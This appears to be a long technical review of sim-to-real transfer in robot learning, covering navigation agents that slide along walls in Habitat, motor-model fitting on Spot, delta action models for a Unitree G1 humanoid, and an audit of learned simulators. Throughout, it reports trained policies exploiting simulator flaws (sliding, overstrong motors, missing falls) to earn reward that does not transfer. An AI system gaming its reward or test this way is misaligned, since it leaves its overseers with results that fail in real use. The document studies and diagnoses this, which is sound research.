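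The depth agent with full noise came first on the robot and in both versions of the scanned room, so an engineer who wanted only the best agent would have chosen correctly using either version. With sliding on, however, its lead was just 0.01.

Sliding may help an agent learn. In *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025) trained simulated agents to find the place shown in a photograph, then tested them with sliding off. An agent with a small vision network succeeded in 31.7% of runs if it had trained without sliding and 54.6% if it had trained with it. Further training without sliding raised the 54.6% to 65.7%. Their explanation is that an agent that keeps getting stuck seldom comes near the goal, so it gets little practice at recognizing it. An agent with a larger vision network that had already learned to compare images did better when it trained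 without sliding from the start, succeeding in 81.7% of runs compared with 59.5% when it trained with sliding.

This may partly explain the result for colour images, since those agents also learned to see from scratch. But Kadian and colleagues gave their agents the goal's position, so the difficulty cannot have been recognizing the goal.

### Stuck against office walls

In *Out of the Box*, Bigazzi, Landi and colleagues (2021) also found this behaviour on the same type of robot. During training in Habitat, they noticed that their agent tended to run into obstacles instead of avoiding them, although its reward included a penalty for each collision. On the robot, agents trained this way tended to get stuck as they tried to slide. The researchers changed the simulator so that an agent had to turn after a collision before it could move forward again. They report that this made the final agent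 more cautious.

They then ran the repaired agent 50 times in an office with desks, chairs and doorways, which took more than ten hours. It reached the goal in 60% of runs. It got stuck or ran out of steps in 14%, and bumped into something in about 60%. It always succeeded on the easiest route, which stayed within one room, but succeeded in 20% of runs on the hardest, which required leaving a room and entering another door on the same side of the corridor.

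This supports the claim that sliding causes trouble on real robots, but it does not replicate the earlier measurements. Bigazzi and colleagues used a different kind of agent, had no scanned copy of the office, and give no success rate for the agent before the repair. Their agent's remaining failures also had a different main cause, its lack of a map beyond the room it was in.

### Sliding in Habitat since 2020

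The competition's organizers quickly turned sliding off for the *Habitat Challenge 2020* (AI Habitat, 2020), citing the exploit as the reason. The top five teams in the main contest could also enter a linked competition with a phase on real robots. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) set out the rules for a parallel contest in finding objects, where sliding was also off. A robot study, *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020), adopted the ban on sliding and the limit of 40 collisions.

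The winner of the 2020 challenge succeeded in only 28% of runs. In 2021, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques* reported that a policy with near-perfect results under ideal conditions succeeded in only 0.3% of runs under the new rules. Those rules also added noise and removed the agent's exact knowledge of its position, so the figures do not show how much of the drop came from disabling sliding.

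Habitat still allows sliding by default. Monaci and colleagues checked the code of six published navigation methods and found that five allowed sliding. The sixth, FGPrompt, came with a configuration file that turned sliding off, but nothing in the code appeared to use that file. When the researchers ran the program, its agents did slide. When they trained and tested the same design themselves, it succeeded in 83.6% of runs with sliding and 31.7% without.

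Two common benchmarks for agents that follow spoken or written directions, such as "go downstairs and stop by the kitchen table", have opposite rules on sliding. *ETPNav* (2023) notes that R2R-CE permits sliding, while RxR-CE forbids it and agents there easily get stuck. The winning entry in a competition on RxR-CE, described in *1st Place Solutions for RxR-Habitat Vision-and-Language Navigation Competition (CVPR 2022)* (2022), compared successive camera images to detect when the agent had stopped moving, then tried other directions until one worked.

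Pham and colleagues measured the effect of allowing sliding by running six published agents, without retraining, on the same 1,839 R2R-CE episodes with sliding on and off. Turning it off lowered success rates by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. It also changed the ranking. OmniNav came first with a 67.5% success rate when it could slide, but third with 31.4% when it could not. Depending on the agent, 44% to 91% of the successful runs that had involved contact with an obstacle failed once sliding was off, compared with 11% to 42% of successful runs without contact. Among the papers Pham and colleagues surveyed that report standard results for this kind of task, only three state whether sliding was on.

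These agents clearly depended on sliding, but Pham and colleagues did not retrain them, so they could not show that training had selected the behaviour because of sliding. Much of the loss came from agents repeatedly pressing into the same obstacle. With sliding off, a simple rule that turned one agent away after a blocked step raised its success rate from 50.5% to 57.6%. Pham and colleagues have not yet tried their method on a physical robot.

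## Tracing Spot's running speed limit to errors in the motor model

Kadian and colleagues stopped simulated agents from sliding along walls by changing one setting. A simulated motor is harder to correct because engineers may know that it is wrong but not which parameters are wrong, or by how much. In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025), Miller, Yu and colleagues at the RAI Institute in Massachusetts estimated these parameters for Spot, a commercial four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, using only recordings from the robot's own sensors. They then retrained their policy in the corrected simulator, and the real robot's top speed rose from about 3.7 m/s to 5.2 m/s.

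Boston Dynamics' *Spot Specifications* lists a top speed of 1.6 m/s for the robot as sold. The final policy more than tripled that speed, but the first learned policy, which used the uncorrected motor model, had already more than doubled it. Correcting the model can therefore account for at most the last 1.5 m/s of the increase.

### What the first runs showed

The policy chooses a target angle for each of Spot's twelve joints 50 times a second. A fixed formula turns each target into a requested torque,

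τ = kₚ(q* − q) − k_d·v,

where q* is the target angle, q is the joint's present angle, v is its speed, kₚ is a stiffness and k_d a damping. The further the target is from the present angle, the more torque the formula requests.

A real motor cannot always deliver the torque that a policy calls for. A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes its supply, so the faster it turns, the less torque it can produce. The torque-speed limit is a curve that gives the greatest torque available at each speed. If the curve in the simulator is wrong, the policy may learn leg movements that the real robot can't match.

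When Miller and colleagues first ran learned policies on Spot, they measured less torque than they expected. The legs swung forward too slowly between steps, and the joints overshot their targets. The researchers decided to re-estimate joint friction and the torque-speed limits, mostly at the knees. Spot has the same motor package at every joint, but each knee motor works through a screw mechanism, which adds friction and makes the available torque depend on the knee's angle.

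Other explanations were less likely. The researchers had timed the messages to the motors and built a 5-millisecond delay into the simulator. Spot's motor controllers also measure the torque they produce and correct it, which rules out some common errors in modelling gears.

### Comparing recordings without lining them up

One way to fit the motor model would be to send the same commands to the real and simulated robots, then adjust the simulated motors until the joint angles agreed at every moment. This works fairly well for a robot with a fixed base, but small errors add up when a robot runs. If the simulated legs cycle 2% too fast, they are half a stride ahead after 25 strides, so they swing forward while the real legs push back. Although the two gaits are almost identical, their joint angles now disagree badly.

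Restarting the simulation from the recorded state every few milliseconds would keep the simulated robot's motion close to the real robot's. But this requires knowing the robot's full state, and Spot's sensors don't directly measure the height of its body. If the height estimate is slightly wrong, the simulation may start with a foot in the air when the real foot was on the ground.

Miller and colleagues therefore ignored timing and compared the collection of all values a signal took during a run on the real robot with the collection from the simulator. The real and simulated robots need the same commands for this, but they don't have to start in exactly the same state.

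One of their two measures was the Wasserstein distance. For two lists of n numbers, x and y, it is

W = min (1/n) Σ |xᵢ − y_π(i)|,

where π pairs each number in the first list with a number in the second, and the minimum runs over all possible pairings. In other words, it is the average distance by which the numbers in one list must move to turn it into the other. For lists of single numbers, sorting both and pairing them in order gives the minimum.

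For example, suppose a real knee turns at 0, 4, 8 and 4 rad/s in successive moments. Simulator A reproduces this motion one moment late, giving 4, 0, 4 and 8. Simulator B has the right timing but makes the knee too strong, giving 0, 4, 12 and 4. Compared moment by moment, A is wrong by 4 rad/s on average and B by only 1, so B looks better. After sorting, the real speeds and A's are both 0, 4, 4 and 8, while B's are 0, 4, 4 and 12. The Wasserstein distance is 0 for A and 1 for B, which correctly identifies B as the simulator with the wrong motor.

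The other measure, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), uses a similarity score k(x, y) that is highest when two values are equal and falls towards zero as they move apart. It is defined by

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are random draws from the robot's data and y and y′ are random draws from the simulator's. If the two sets have the same distribution, values from different sets are as similar on average as values from the same set, and the MMD is zero.

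### Fitting eight numbers

For the recordings, the researchers ran the first policy on Spot through four sequences of commands, five times each: running forward at 4 m/s, moving at moderate speed in each of six directions, changing commands at random, and following a person's commands. From every run they took the joint angles, the joint speeds and the policy's outputs, and multiplied each by its constant in the torque formula. This puts all three in units of torque, so none dominates the comparison just because its numbers are larger.

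They let eight parameters vary. Two were friction values, one for the hips and one for the knees. The other six described the knee's torque-speed limit, with three for each direction of motion: the maximum torque, the speed at which the available torque starts to fall, and the speed at which it reaches zero.

| Parameter | Starting value | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| Hip friction | 0 Nm | 0.008 Nm |
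| Knee friction | 0 Nm | 0.180 Nm |
| Greatest knee torque | 70 and −70 Nm | 97.00 and −108.79 Nm |
| Speed at which torque starts to fall | 0 rad/s | 9.48 and −8.32 rad/s |
| Speed at which no torque is left | 20 and −20 rad/s | 25.03 and −22.22 rad/s |

They found the fitted values with CMA-ES (Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy), a search method that needs only a score for each candidate. It draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution around its current best guess, then moves and reshapes the distribution towards those that scored well. Each candidate was a set of eight numbers, and its score was the mismatch between the simulated and recorded runs. The search ran for 100 iterations of ten candidates each, so it tried 1,000 versions of the simulator.

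An engineer can check the fitted values against the robot's hardware. The fitted knee friction is more than 20 times the hip friction, as the screw mechanism would suggest. If torque falls linearly between the two fitted speeds, a knee turning at 15 rad/s can supply about 63 of its 97 Nm. A neural network trained to imitate the motor might have matched the recordings as well, but it would not have produced physical values to check. It would also have needed reliable torque measurements, which many robots cannot provide.

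Miller and colleagues then trained a new policy with the fitted values and tested it on an outdoor track. The robot sustained 5.2 m/s using a gait that lifts all four feet off the ground at once, a gait that had previously failed on the robot. They also had the old and new policies accelerate to 4.0 m/s, both in simulation and on the robot. The new policy's knee commands, torques and body speed on the robot matched its simulation more closely than the old policy's did.

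This is good evidence that the motor model had been holding the robot back. It is weaker evidence about which part of the model was responsible, because the researchers compared policies only with and without the whole fitted set. They also made minor changes to the reward when they retrained, which may have contributed.

The recordings came from a policy that could not run faster than about 3.8 m/s, yet the fitted simulator was accurate enough to train one that ran at 5.2 m/s. A torque-speed curve describes how motors behave in general, which probably helped the simulator stay accurate beyond the recorded speeds. During training, the researchers varied the floor, the robot's mass and its starting state, but not joint friction or torque limits. In Muratore and colleagues' experiments with a plate and a cart, policies trained on a single simulator nearly always failed. Spot's policy succeeded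 with a single motor model, probably because that model was close to the truth.

### The power limit that remained

The comparison at 4.0 m/s also revealed an error that the fit had not removed. On the robot, both policies had trouble producing enough torque in one direction while swinging a leg forward. This slowed the swing, so the joint fell further behind its target and the formula's torque command rose further. Miller and colleagues attribute this to limits on how much power Spot can distribute to its motors, which their simulator did not include. The problem affected the new policy less than the old one.

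Farbod Farshidian, one of the researchers, says that Spot's batteries could not supply enough power for it to run faster (Evan Ackerman, *Reinforcement Learning Triples Spot's Running Speed*, *IEEE Spectrum*, 2025). He had expected to reach the motors' limits first. The team had no access to the battery voltages, so they could not add this effect to the simulator.

That also means they inferred the battery's role without measuring it. The inference is plausible, but the fitted motor values may include some of the battery's effect. Power is torque multiplied by speed, so a power shortage reduces torque most when a joint is moving fast, much as a motor's own limit does. The joint data alone may not be enough to separate the two effects. A curve for a single knee also can't fully represent a shared battery, because the power left for that knee depends on what the other eleven motors are drawing.

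The trials on Spot therefore identified errors in the friction and torque limits well enough to repair them, and pointed to a power limit that the researchers could describe but not yet model. The RAI Institute says in its review of its work in 2025 that its engineers modeled the power system of another robot, a jumping bicycle, from motor torque to battery voltage. It credits this and other refinements with significantly reducing the reality gap, but gives no figure for the power model alone.

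### Did the first policy exploit its motors?

A policy trained with simulated motors that are too strong can exploit the error by learning a gait that only such motors could sustain. But it may also learn an ordinary gait and get less torque on the real robot than it commands. The researchers could have told these cases apart by rerunning Spot's first policy in the corrected simulator, but they don't report doing so. The symptoms fit the second case, an ordinary modelling error. The first policy still ran at 3.7 m/s on the real robot, so most of its skill did not depend on the flaw.

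In *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that policies exploit missing torque-speed limits. They built BlackPanther2, a 36.5 kg four-legged robot, and trained policies for it with several motor models. The crudest model allowed full torque up to the motor's top speed. The most detailed included a voltage loss, ignored by simpler models, that reduces the torque available at high speed.

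When the researchers ran the policies in a second simulator with realistic limits, the one trained with the detailed motor model reached 12.4 m/s and the one trained with the crude model reached 11.0 m/s. The crude model reduced top speed by 11%, much less than the collapse that would indicate a clear exploit. A policy trained with the detailed model but a less careful schedule of speed commands also reached only 11.0 m/s. The researchers did not run these comparisons on hardware.

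Tao and colleagues ran their best policy on the robot outdoors, where it reached 11.65 m/s, or 94% of its simulated speed. They also list simulated and outdoor speeds from earlier papers for three other running robots. Hound, which was also trained with torque-speed limits, kept 91% of its simulated speed, while the other two kept 68% and 61%. These robots differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the pattern is consistent with the results on Spot.

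### Matching body-sensor data on a smaller robot

The Spot study did not test whether comparing distributions finds the right parameters, because nobody knew the true ones. Dao and Fern (2026), in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, tested this with a simulated Unitree Go2 in place of the real robot. They gave it hidden values of joint friction and motor inertia, recorded it walking, and tried to recover the values from the recordings.

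The researchers used only the Wasserstein distance because they found MMD unnecessary. To save computation, they calculated it separately for each joint and averaged the results. With perfect recordings, moment-by-moment matching recovered the hidden values almost exactly, and distribution matching was nearly as good. They then added random torques to the stand-in robot and shifted its recordings by up to a tenth of a second. At the highest noise level, the average error in the recovered values was 18.7% with distribution matching and 86.3% with moment-by-moment matching of the same signals. Even when moment-by-moment matching also used the body's true position and velocity, the error was 37.8%.

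On the real Go2, Dao and Fern tied a spring to one hind leg to create a large mismatch with the simulator. Friction values can't represent a spring, so they fitted a small neural network that adds a correction to the simulated joint's torque. They used 64 four-second recordings, or just over four minutes of data. (Other researchers learn corrections by replaying recorded motions in the simulator, often with motion capture.) Before the correction, a command to walk forward at 1 m/s for four seconds left the robot 2.0 m from where it should have been along its path. After they added the correction and retrained the policy, the error was 0.18 m. The robot could also walk sideways in a direction where it had previously failed.

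The researchers repeated the procedure on an unmodified Go2 walking on its hind legs. In the worst case, a sideways command, the robot's forward drift fell from 1.2 m to 0.2 m. Its position drifted slightly more than before when it turned in one direction, though they measured distances by hand, to within about 5 cm.

### What a good match can hide

The same method failed on Digit, a humanoid from Agility Robotics. Digit's policy walked backwards in simulation but consistently fell on the real robot, so Dao and Fern had no recordings of it walking backwards properly. They could make the simulator match the data they had, but the simulator never reproduced the fall, and retrained policies failed in the same way. Adding recordings of falls would not have solved this, because an unstable robot can fall in many ways and the search can match a fall by making the simulated robot fail for an unrelated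 reason.

Distributions also discard information about how movements are coordinated. In a trot, diagonally opposite legs move together, while in a pace the two legs on one side do. If each leg goes through the same cycle in both gaits, comparing one joint at a time gives a distance of zero between the gaits. Dao and Fern argue that this matters little for the corrections they fit, because those affect individual joints much more than the coordination between joints. That seems reasonable for friction, but less so for an error in how the joints are connected.

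*Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of error. Each leg of the four-legged robot in the study has a motor that moves the lower leg through a linkage. Simulators often replace this with a simple chain that has one motor at the hip and another at the knee. The usual conversion between the two handles angles and torques correctly but leaves out some inertia. When the real leg swings from the hip with its knee held at a fixed bend, both motors turn, whereas in the simulated chain only the hip motor does. In a typical walking posture, the simulated leg had an inertia of 0.041 kg m² about the hip, compared with 0.072 kg m² in a model that the researchers corrected with measurements.

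The researchers trained policies in four versions of the simulator: one uncorrected, one uncorrected but with the legs' masses and inertias widely randomized, one with the motors' inertia and damping corrected, and one with the linkage corrected as well. Each policy learned to rock the robot's body five times a second with its feet on the ground. The real robot stood with one foot on a plate that measured force.

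In all four versions of the simulator, the speed of the rocking matched reality to within 5% of its measured range. The forces under the foot matched much less closely, with a typical error of 27.1 N in the uncorrected simulator, 9.5 N with the motors corrected, and 10.2 N with the linkage corrected too. The randomized version's error was smaller than the uncorrected version's but larger than that of either corrected version.

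The body's motion was a poor signal for finding this error because each policy had learned to control that motion. A policy that follows the rocking command in its own simulator has learned to apply whatever forces that simulator requires. If the simulated legs are too easy to swing, those forces will be wrong even when the motion is right, so an engineer who recorded only the motion would have accepted all four simulators.

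The flaw did matter once the robot walked. Hong and colleagues drove it around a circle five times with a policy trained in each version of the simulator and compared its forward speed and turning rate with simulation. The average gap was 17.3% of the commanded values for the uncorrected simulator and 9.9% for the fully corrected one. Wide randomization varied masses and inertias but did not supply the missing connection between the joints, and its gap was 21.5%, larger than with no correction.

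Force plates are uncommon outside laboratories, but joint torque can be estimated from motor currents. In a separate test with a leg moving freely in the air, the uncorrected simulator's torques were wrong by 3.6 Nm at the hip and 4.9 Nm at the knee, and the full correction reduced these errors to 0.9 and 0.6 Nm. Torque data could therefore have exposed the problem without a force plate. Miller and colleagues were partly protected against such an error on Spot because they matched joint angles, joint speeds and policy outputs, which together determine the requested torque, but they did not compare contact forces.

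### The case against fitting too closely

*Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein, Masetty et al., 2026) accepts that careful fitting has worked well and cites Spot as an example. But it argues, drawing on work with Apptronik's humanoid Apollo, that careful fitting can also hold a team back.

Part of the objection is about engineering effort. Physics engines calculate contact and friction differently, so values fitted in one may be wrong in another. A team that has spent months fitting one simulator and building its deployment software around it may find switching to a second too much work. Morgenstein and colleagues call this simulator lock-in. Lock-in also makes exploits harder to catch, because the team has no other simulator in which to check a policy.

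Early in training, a policy explores by adding random changes to its joint targets. On a light robot, these produce a stutter that soon becomes small steps. A heavy robot needs stiffer joint control to hold itself up, so the same changes require far more torque and quickly reach the motors' limits. Morgenstein and colleagues estimate that if every length is multiplied by c, the required stiffness grows as c⁴ but the motors' torque only as c³. A humanoid one and a half times as large therefore needs about 5.1 times the stiffness but has only about 3.4 times the torque, so it reaches its limits with random changes two-thirds as large. Lowering the stiffness can make learning easier, but the policy will then transfer poorly.

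Their solution uses two simulators. They first train a policy on a simplified Apollo with low stiffness and no joint friction, delays, or limits on torque and speed. During this training, a second network learns to predict the simulated robot's next pose. They then train a new policy in a carefully fitted simulator, rewarding it for following the predicted poses, and run that policy on the real robot.

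The Spot result is weak evidence about whether realistic motor limits hinder learning, because they barely restrict exploration on a robot like Spot. Its stiffness setting is 60 Nm per radian, so at low speed a knee target would have to be about 1.6 radians, or 93 degrees, from the knee's present angle to command the full 97 Nm. BlackPanther2 did best with the strictest motor model, but it weighs about the same as Spot, so a large humanoid could behave differently.

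The Spot study is more reassuring about lock-in. Its recordings describe the robot and are not tied to any simulator, so a team could rerun the search with them to fit the same eight numbers in another physics engine. Reusing the recordings would not spare the team the work of rebuilding the deployment software or modelling a humanoid's more complicated joints.

Morgenstein and colleagues still rely on fitting, since the policy that runs on Apollo finishes its training in a simulator that they have checked extensively against hardware. That second stage is essential because a policy trained without torque limits can learn motions that no real motor could produce, and the fitted simulator has to filter them out. The researchers report that policies trained this way can run on Apollo without further adjustment, but they do not compare them with policies trained in the fitted simulator from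 the start. Until someone makes that comparison on a heavy robot, the case for the extra stage rests mainly on the scaling argument.

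## Replaying a humanoid's real motions to correct its simulator

Miller and colleagues ignored timing when they compared Spot with its simulator, because the two soon fall out of step. For a humanoid that jumps or kicks, timing matters more, since a foot that lands a moment too early can tip the robot over. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, kept the timing. They recorded a Unitree G1 humanoid with motion capture cameras, replayed its commands in the simulator from the same starting states, and trained a neural network to alter the commands until the simulated robot moved like the real one. This is an example of real-to-sim replay, which means feeding commands recorded on the real robot into the simulator to see where its motion departs from the recording. (Engineers also replay the motions of robot arms that handle objects.)

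The researchers then retrained their policies in the corrected simulator. On the real robot, the new policies followed two test motions 18% and 30% more closely than the old ones. Two G1 robots broke while the team collected the recordings.

### From a video to a recording

Gao and colleagues wanted the G1, a humanoid 1.35 m tall, to copy agile human movements such as jumps, kicks and the celebrations of famous athletes. They filmed people performing these movements and used software to reconstruct the motions in three dimensions. They then had a simulated human figure attempt each motion, discarded those that were physically impossible, and fitted the rest to the G1's proportions.

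Each policy learns to follow one reference motion. It receives recent readings of the robot's joints, rotation and tilt, along with its own last few commands and a number that rises from 0 to 1 over the motion. It outputs target angles for 23 joints, and its reward is higher the closer the robot stays to the reference motion.

Jumps are hard to learn this way. A policy that keeps failing to land may learn to stay on the ground, because that avoids the penalty for a bad landing. The researchers therefore ended an attempt at first only if the robot strayed 1.5 m from the reference, then gradually tightened the limit to 0.3 m. They also started attempts at random points in the motion, so the policy could practise landing before it had learned to take off.

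These first policies followed the motions poorly on the real robot. This looks like ordinary modelling error, since Gao and colleagues describe no strange behaviour that the simulator had rewarded. The cameras and onboard sensors recorded the command aₜ and the state sₜ at every step of the real runs. The state consists of the position, orientation and velocity of the robot's body and the angle and speed of every joint.

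### Changing the commands until the motions match

When the researchers start a simulated robot in a recorded state and replay the recorded commands, the robot's motion drifts away from the recording. They measured this drift using a second simulator in place of the real robot. The average position error across the body was 19.5 mm for quarter-second replays and 80.8 mm for one-second replays.

To remove the drift, they trained a network called a delta action model. It takes the state and the command and outputs a change to the command, Δaₜ = π^Δ(sₜ, aₜ). The simulator then calculates

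ŝₜ₊₁ = f_sim(sₜ, aₜ + Δaₜ),

where f_sim is its ordinary physics and ŝₜ₊₁ should match the next state in the recording, sₜ₊₁. Nobody knows the right Δaₜ in advance, so the network learns by reinforcement learning. Each attempt starts in a recorded state. The reward rises as the simulated body gets closer to the recorded one and falls as the changes to the commands get larger.

The researchers then freeze this network and place it between the policy and the simulator. The policy trains further, with its original reward, in a simulator that follows

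sₜ₊₁ = f_sim(sₜ, aₜ + π^Δ(sₜ, aₜ)),

where aₜ is now the policy's own command. Finally, they run the policy on the real robot without the delta action model.

Gao and colleagues leave out the delta action model when the policy runs on the real robot, because the model gives the simulated robot weaknesses that the real one already has. In their example, the simulated robot can jump only because its motors are modelled as too strong, and the real robot stays on the floor when it receives the same commands. The delta action model learns to weaken the leg commands until the simulated robot can't jump either, and the policy must then learn to cope with weaker legs.

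For example, suppose a policy sets a knee's target 30 degrees beyond its present angle, but the real knee moves as the simulated one would with a target only 24 degrees away. The correction is −6 degrees. If the correction is always a fifth of the command, the policy can learn to command 37.5 degrees, which the delta action model reduces to 30. On the real robot, a 37.5-degree command then produces the motion that a 30-degree command produced in the uncorrected simulator. This works only while the real motor has torque to spare.

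Gao and colleagues tried two ways of subtracting the correction from the old policy's commands instead of retraining it. Both tracked the motions worse than the old policy did with no correction. They consider only the next step and can lead the robot into states that the recordings didn't cover.

### Results on the real robot

Most of the evidence for ASAP comes from tests between simulators, using 43 motions. In one-second replays, the delta action model cut the position error from 80.8 mm to 37.9 mm. System identification reduced it only to 77.6 mm, and a network that corrected the simulator's predicted states instead of the commands reduced it to 68.1 mm. In quarter-second replays in the same simulator, none of the three methods helped noticeably.

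The system identification in this comparison was quite limited. The researchers tried three values for each parameter, shifting the body's centre of mass by up to 2 cm and changing its mass and the joint controllers' settings by up to 5%. They didn't fit joint friction or torque limits, which Miller and colleagues corrected on Spot. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a delta action model beats careful system identification.

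On the real G1, Gao and colleagues compared the retrained policies only with the original ones. They tested two motions: the kick, which was among the recorded motions, and a new one, the "Silencer", a celebration by the basketball player LeBron James that involves balancing on one leg.

| Motion | Error | Original policy | Retrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick | Position in the room | 61.2 mm | 50.2 mm |
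| Kick | Position relative to the robot's own body | 43.5 mm | 40.1 mm |
| Silencer | Position in the room | 159 mm | 112 mm |
| Silencer | Position relative to the robot's own body | 55.3 mm | 47.5 mm |

The error in the robot's posture fell by 8% for the kick and 14% for the Silencer, a smaller improvement than for its position in the room. The paper's conclusion reports reductions of up to 52.7% in real-robot tasks, but the largest reduction in position error in this comparison is 30%.

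Gao and colleagues don't give the number of runs behind these averages or how much the runs varied, so it's hard to know whether an 11 mm improvement on the kick is more than chance. The retrained policies also had extra training, which might have helped even without the correction. In a test between simulators, the researchers checked whether random changes to the commands would work as well as the delta action model. Training with random changes reduced the error to 150 mm at best, compared with 126 mm for the delta action model. They report no such check on the robot.

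### Two damaged robots and four ankle joints

The researchers chose five motions to record, partly for safety: a kick, a forward jump, a step forward and back, a balance on one foot, and a jump on one foot. They ran each motion 30 times, for 150 runs in all. Between runs, a walking policy kept the robot upright so nobody had to reset it by hand. They also recorded ten minutes of walking.

The fast motions quickly overheated the joint motors, and two G1 robots were "broken to some extent" by the end. In simulation, a correction for all 23 joints had needed more than 400 recorded motions. On hardware, the team used only 100 recordings to train a correction for four joints, two in each ankle.

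They picked the ankles because the G1 moves them through a mechanical linkage that is hard to model. Hong and colleagues found a similar problem in a four-legged robot's leg. The choice is sensible, but it means the real-robot results don't show how well a whole-body correction would work on hardware.

Part of the difficulty is recording the same violent motions that the policy has to perform. *Contact-UAN* (Fey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead learned a correction from 6.5 minutes of walking on a G1, recorded without motion capture, and used it to train policies for running, pushing and jumping. (Dao and Fern also avoided motion capture, by matching distributions.) The Contact-UAN network's only inputs are each joint's speed and its distance from its target over the last 60 milliseconds, and joints with the same type of motor share one network. A correction learned for a knee motor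 during walking can therefore carry over to a run or a jump.

The corrected running policy used 20% less torque than an uncorrected one at similar speeds, in five runs per speed over a course of about 9 m. When commanded to run at 3 m/s, the uncorrected policy overheated the motors within seconds and triggered the robot's protective shutdown. The corrected policy reached 3.13 m/s.

The jumping trials may have exposed an exploit. Fey and colleagues first trained two policies to copy a recorded jump, one with the correction and one without, and both worked on the robot. They then trained each policy further with a reward for height. The uncorrected policy failed on landing, while the corrected one jumped higher than before and landed stably. Fey and colleagues suspect that the uncorrected policy had learned to exploit errors in the motor model. This is plausible, since a reward for height favours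 using any strength that the simulated motors have and the real ones lack. The researchers don't report rerunning the failed policy in the corrected simulator, which would have tested the idea. The uncorrected policies also trained with more domain randomization, so the correction was not the only difference.

### A correction does not identify its cause

A delta action model can make a simulator reproduce a failure without identifying the cause. The 6-degree correction to the knee could mean that the motor delivers 20% less torque than its model. Ignoring gravity and damping, it could also mean that the leg has 25% more inertia than its model, since either error would reduce the leg's acceleration to 80% of the simulated value. A low battery could temporarily produce the same correction.

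The cause may not matter when training a policy to repeat the same motion under the same conditions, but it does when conditions change. If the battery was low during the recordings, a policy retrained with the correction will push too hard once the battery is charged. The cause might also be a fault in the deployment software, such as commands that reach the motors late. The delta action model would then reproduce the delay, the policy would learn to compensate for it, and the robot would perform worse after an engineer fixed the software.

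The size of the correction at each joint can suggest which joints the simulator models badly, but it can also mislead. In one test between simulators, Gao and colleagues found the largest corrections at the ankles and knees, and the corrections differed between the left and right sides of the body. A real robot's left and right motors might well differ because of wear. Two simulators that load the same symmetrical robot would have no such difference, so the asymmetry probably came from the motions or the training. On the real G1, the four-joint correction could act only at the ankles. If the simulator also modelled the knees badly, the ankle corrections would have had to compensate as far as they could.

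Errors in the replay can end up in the correction too. When a real robot stands still, the floor pushes up with a force equal to its weight. Many simulators calculate this force from how far the foot sinks into the floor, so a tiny error in height changes the force greatly. In Fey and colleagues' model of the G1, raising the body by 2 mm removes about half the force under the feet, and tilting it by 2 degrees changes the supporting moment by about 45%. If a replay starts with such an error, the simulated robot drops or tips for reasons unrelated to its motors, and the network learns to correct for that. The height that gives the right force depends on the simulator's floor as well as on where the real foot was, so better cameras would not solve the problem.

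Fey and colleagues therefore trained separate networks to estimate, from the onboard sensors, the foot position that would give the right force in the simulator. They tested the method with a modified simulator in place of the real robot. The resulting policies stayed up for 20 seconds in 96.7% of runs, compared with 49.8% when they used a cruder estimate of the foot position. The correction also cut the average joint error from 0.072 to 0.018 radians when replays began in exactly the right state, so it also accounted for some of the motors' behavior.

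*QuadVerse* (2026), a study of a four-legged robot on rough ground, takes a similar precaution. It adjusts the simulated terrain before training the correction, so that errors in the terrain don't end up in the model of the motors.

It makes sense to rule out causes one at a time when using replay for diagnosis. Engineers can check the timing of the commands and weigh the parts before they train a correction. A correction that uses data from only one joint at a time is also easier to interpret because it can reproduce fewer errors, but it misses errors that involve several joints. Fey and colleagues acknowledge that their network can't represent interactions between motors, and a linkage like the one in the G1's ankle may create them.

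### Beyond the recorded motions

A correction is most trustworthy for motions like those in the recordings. The result for the Silencer shows that ASAP's correction can be useful for a new motion, but this is only one motion, and the recordings included other motions that involve balancing on one foot. In simulation, Gao and colleagues found that the replay error on new motions fell as they added recordings. *From Experts to a Generalist* (2025), which builds on ASAP, groups similar human motions and trains a separate correction for each group. It reports that these fit better than a single correction for every motion, which suggests that what a network learns from one kind of motion is not always right for another.

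During retraining, the policy explores motions that nobody has recorded, where the correction is a guess. If the guess happens to make the simulated legs stronger, the policy can exploit the correction just as it could exploit an error in the original simulator. *QuadVerse* limits the damage by capping the size of the correction,

aₜ′ = aₜ + clip(Δaₜ, −δ, δ),

where clip replaces any value outside the range from −δ to δ with the nearest end of it. The cap limits how wrong the correction can be without making it right.

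ASAP also keeps the physics engine, which is another safeguard. Gravity still acts on the simulated robot, so the robot will fall if a policy makes it lean too far, even if the recordings contain no falls. A simulator made entirely of a neural network has to learn about falling from data.

### Simulators trained on recordings without falls

The Robotic World Model (RWM) is a simulator of this kind for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. It predicts the robot's next state from the last 32 states and commands, then uses that prediction to make the next one. A later version, RWM-U, adds a measure of uncertainty. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, the audit described earlier, examined both versions. For the audit, an independent researcher rebuilt the simulator from its published code and 10,000 recorded steps, working mostly on a 2017 laptop.

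The audit used no real robot. The recorded steps, 200 seconds of trotting on flat ground, came from a physics simulator, and the auditor built another physics model of ANYmal D by hand to test policies.

Because the recordings contained no falls, the rebuilt simulators hardly ever predicted one, and policies trained in three of them fell in every physics test. A policy released by RWM's developers fell in only one of 80 episodes, so walking in the physics model was possible. The failing policies had earned between 3.8 and 5.1 points of reward in the rebuilt simulators. Another policy, which fell in only 10% of its physics episodes, had earned 2.1 points in the simulator that the developers released.

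If a policy scores high in one simulator but fails in another with better physics, while a different policy keeps walking there, that is strong evidence that it exploited the first simulator. The failing policies' states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded training data as those of the developers' policy. In those states, the rebuilt simulators predicted at most 12% of falls that occurred within the next 0.2 seconds, even when the auditor supplied the true movements leading up to them.

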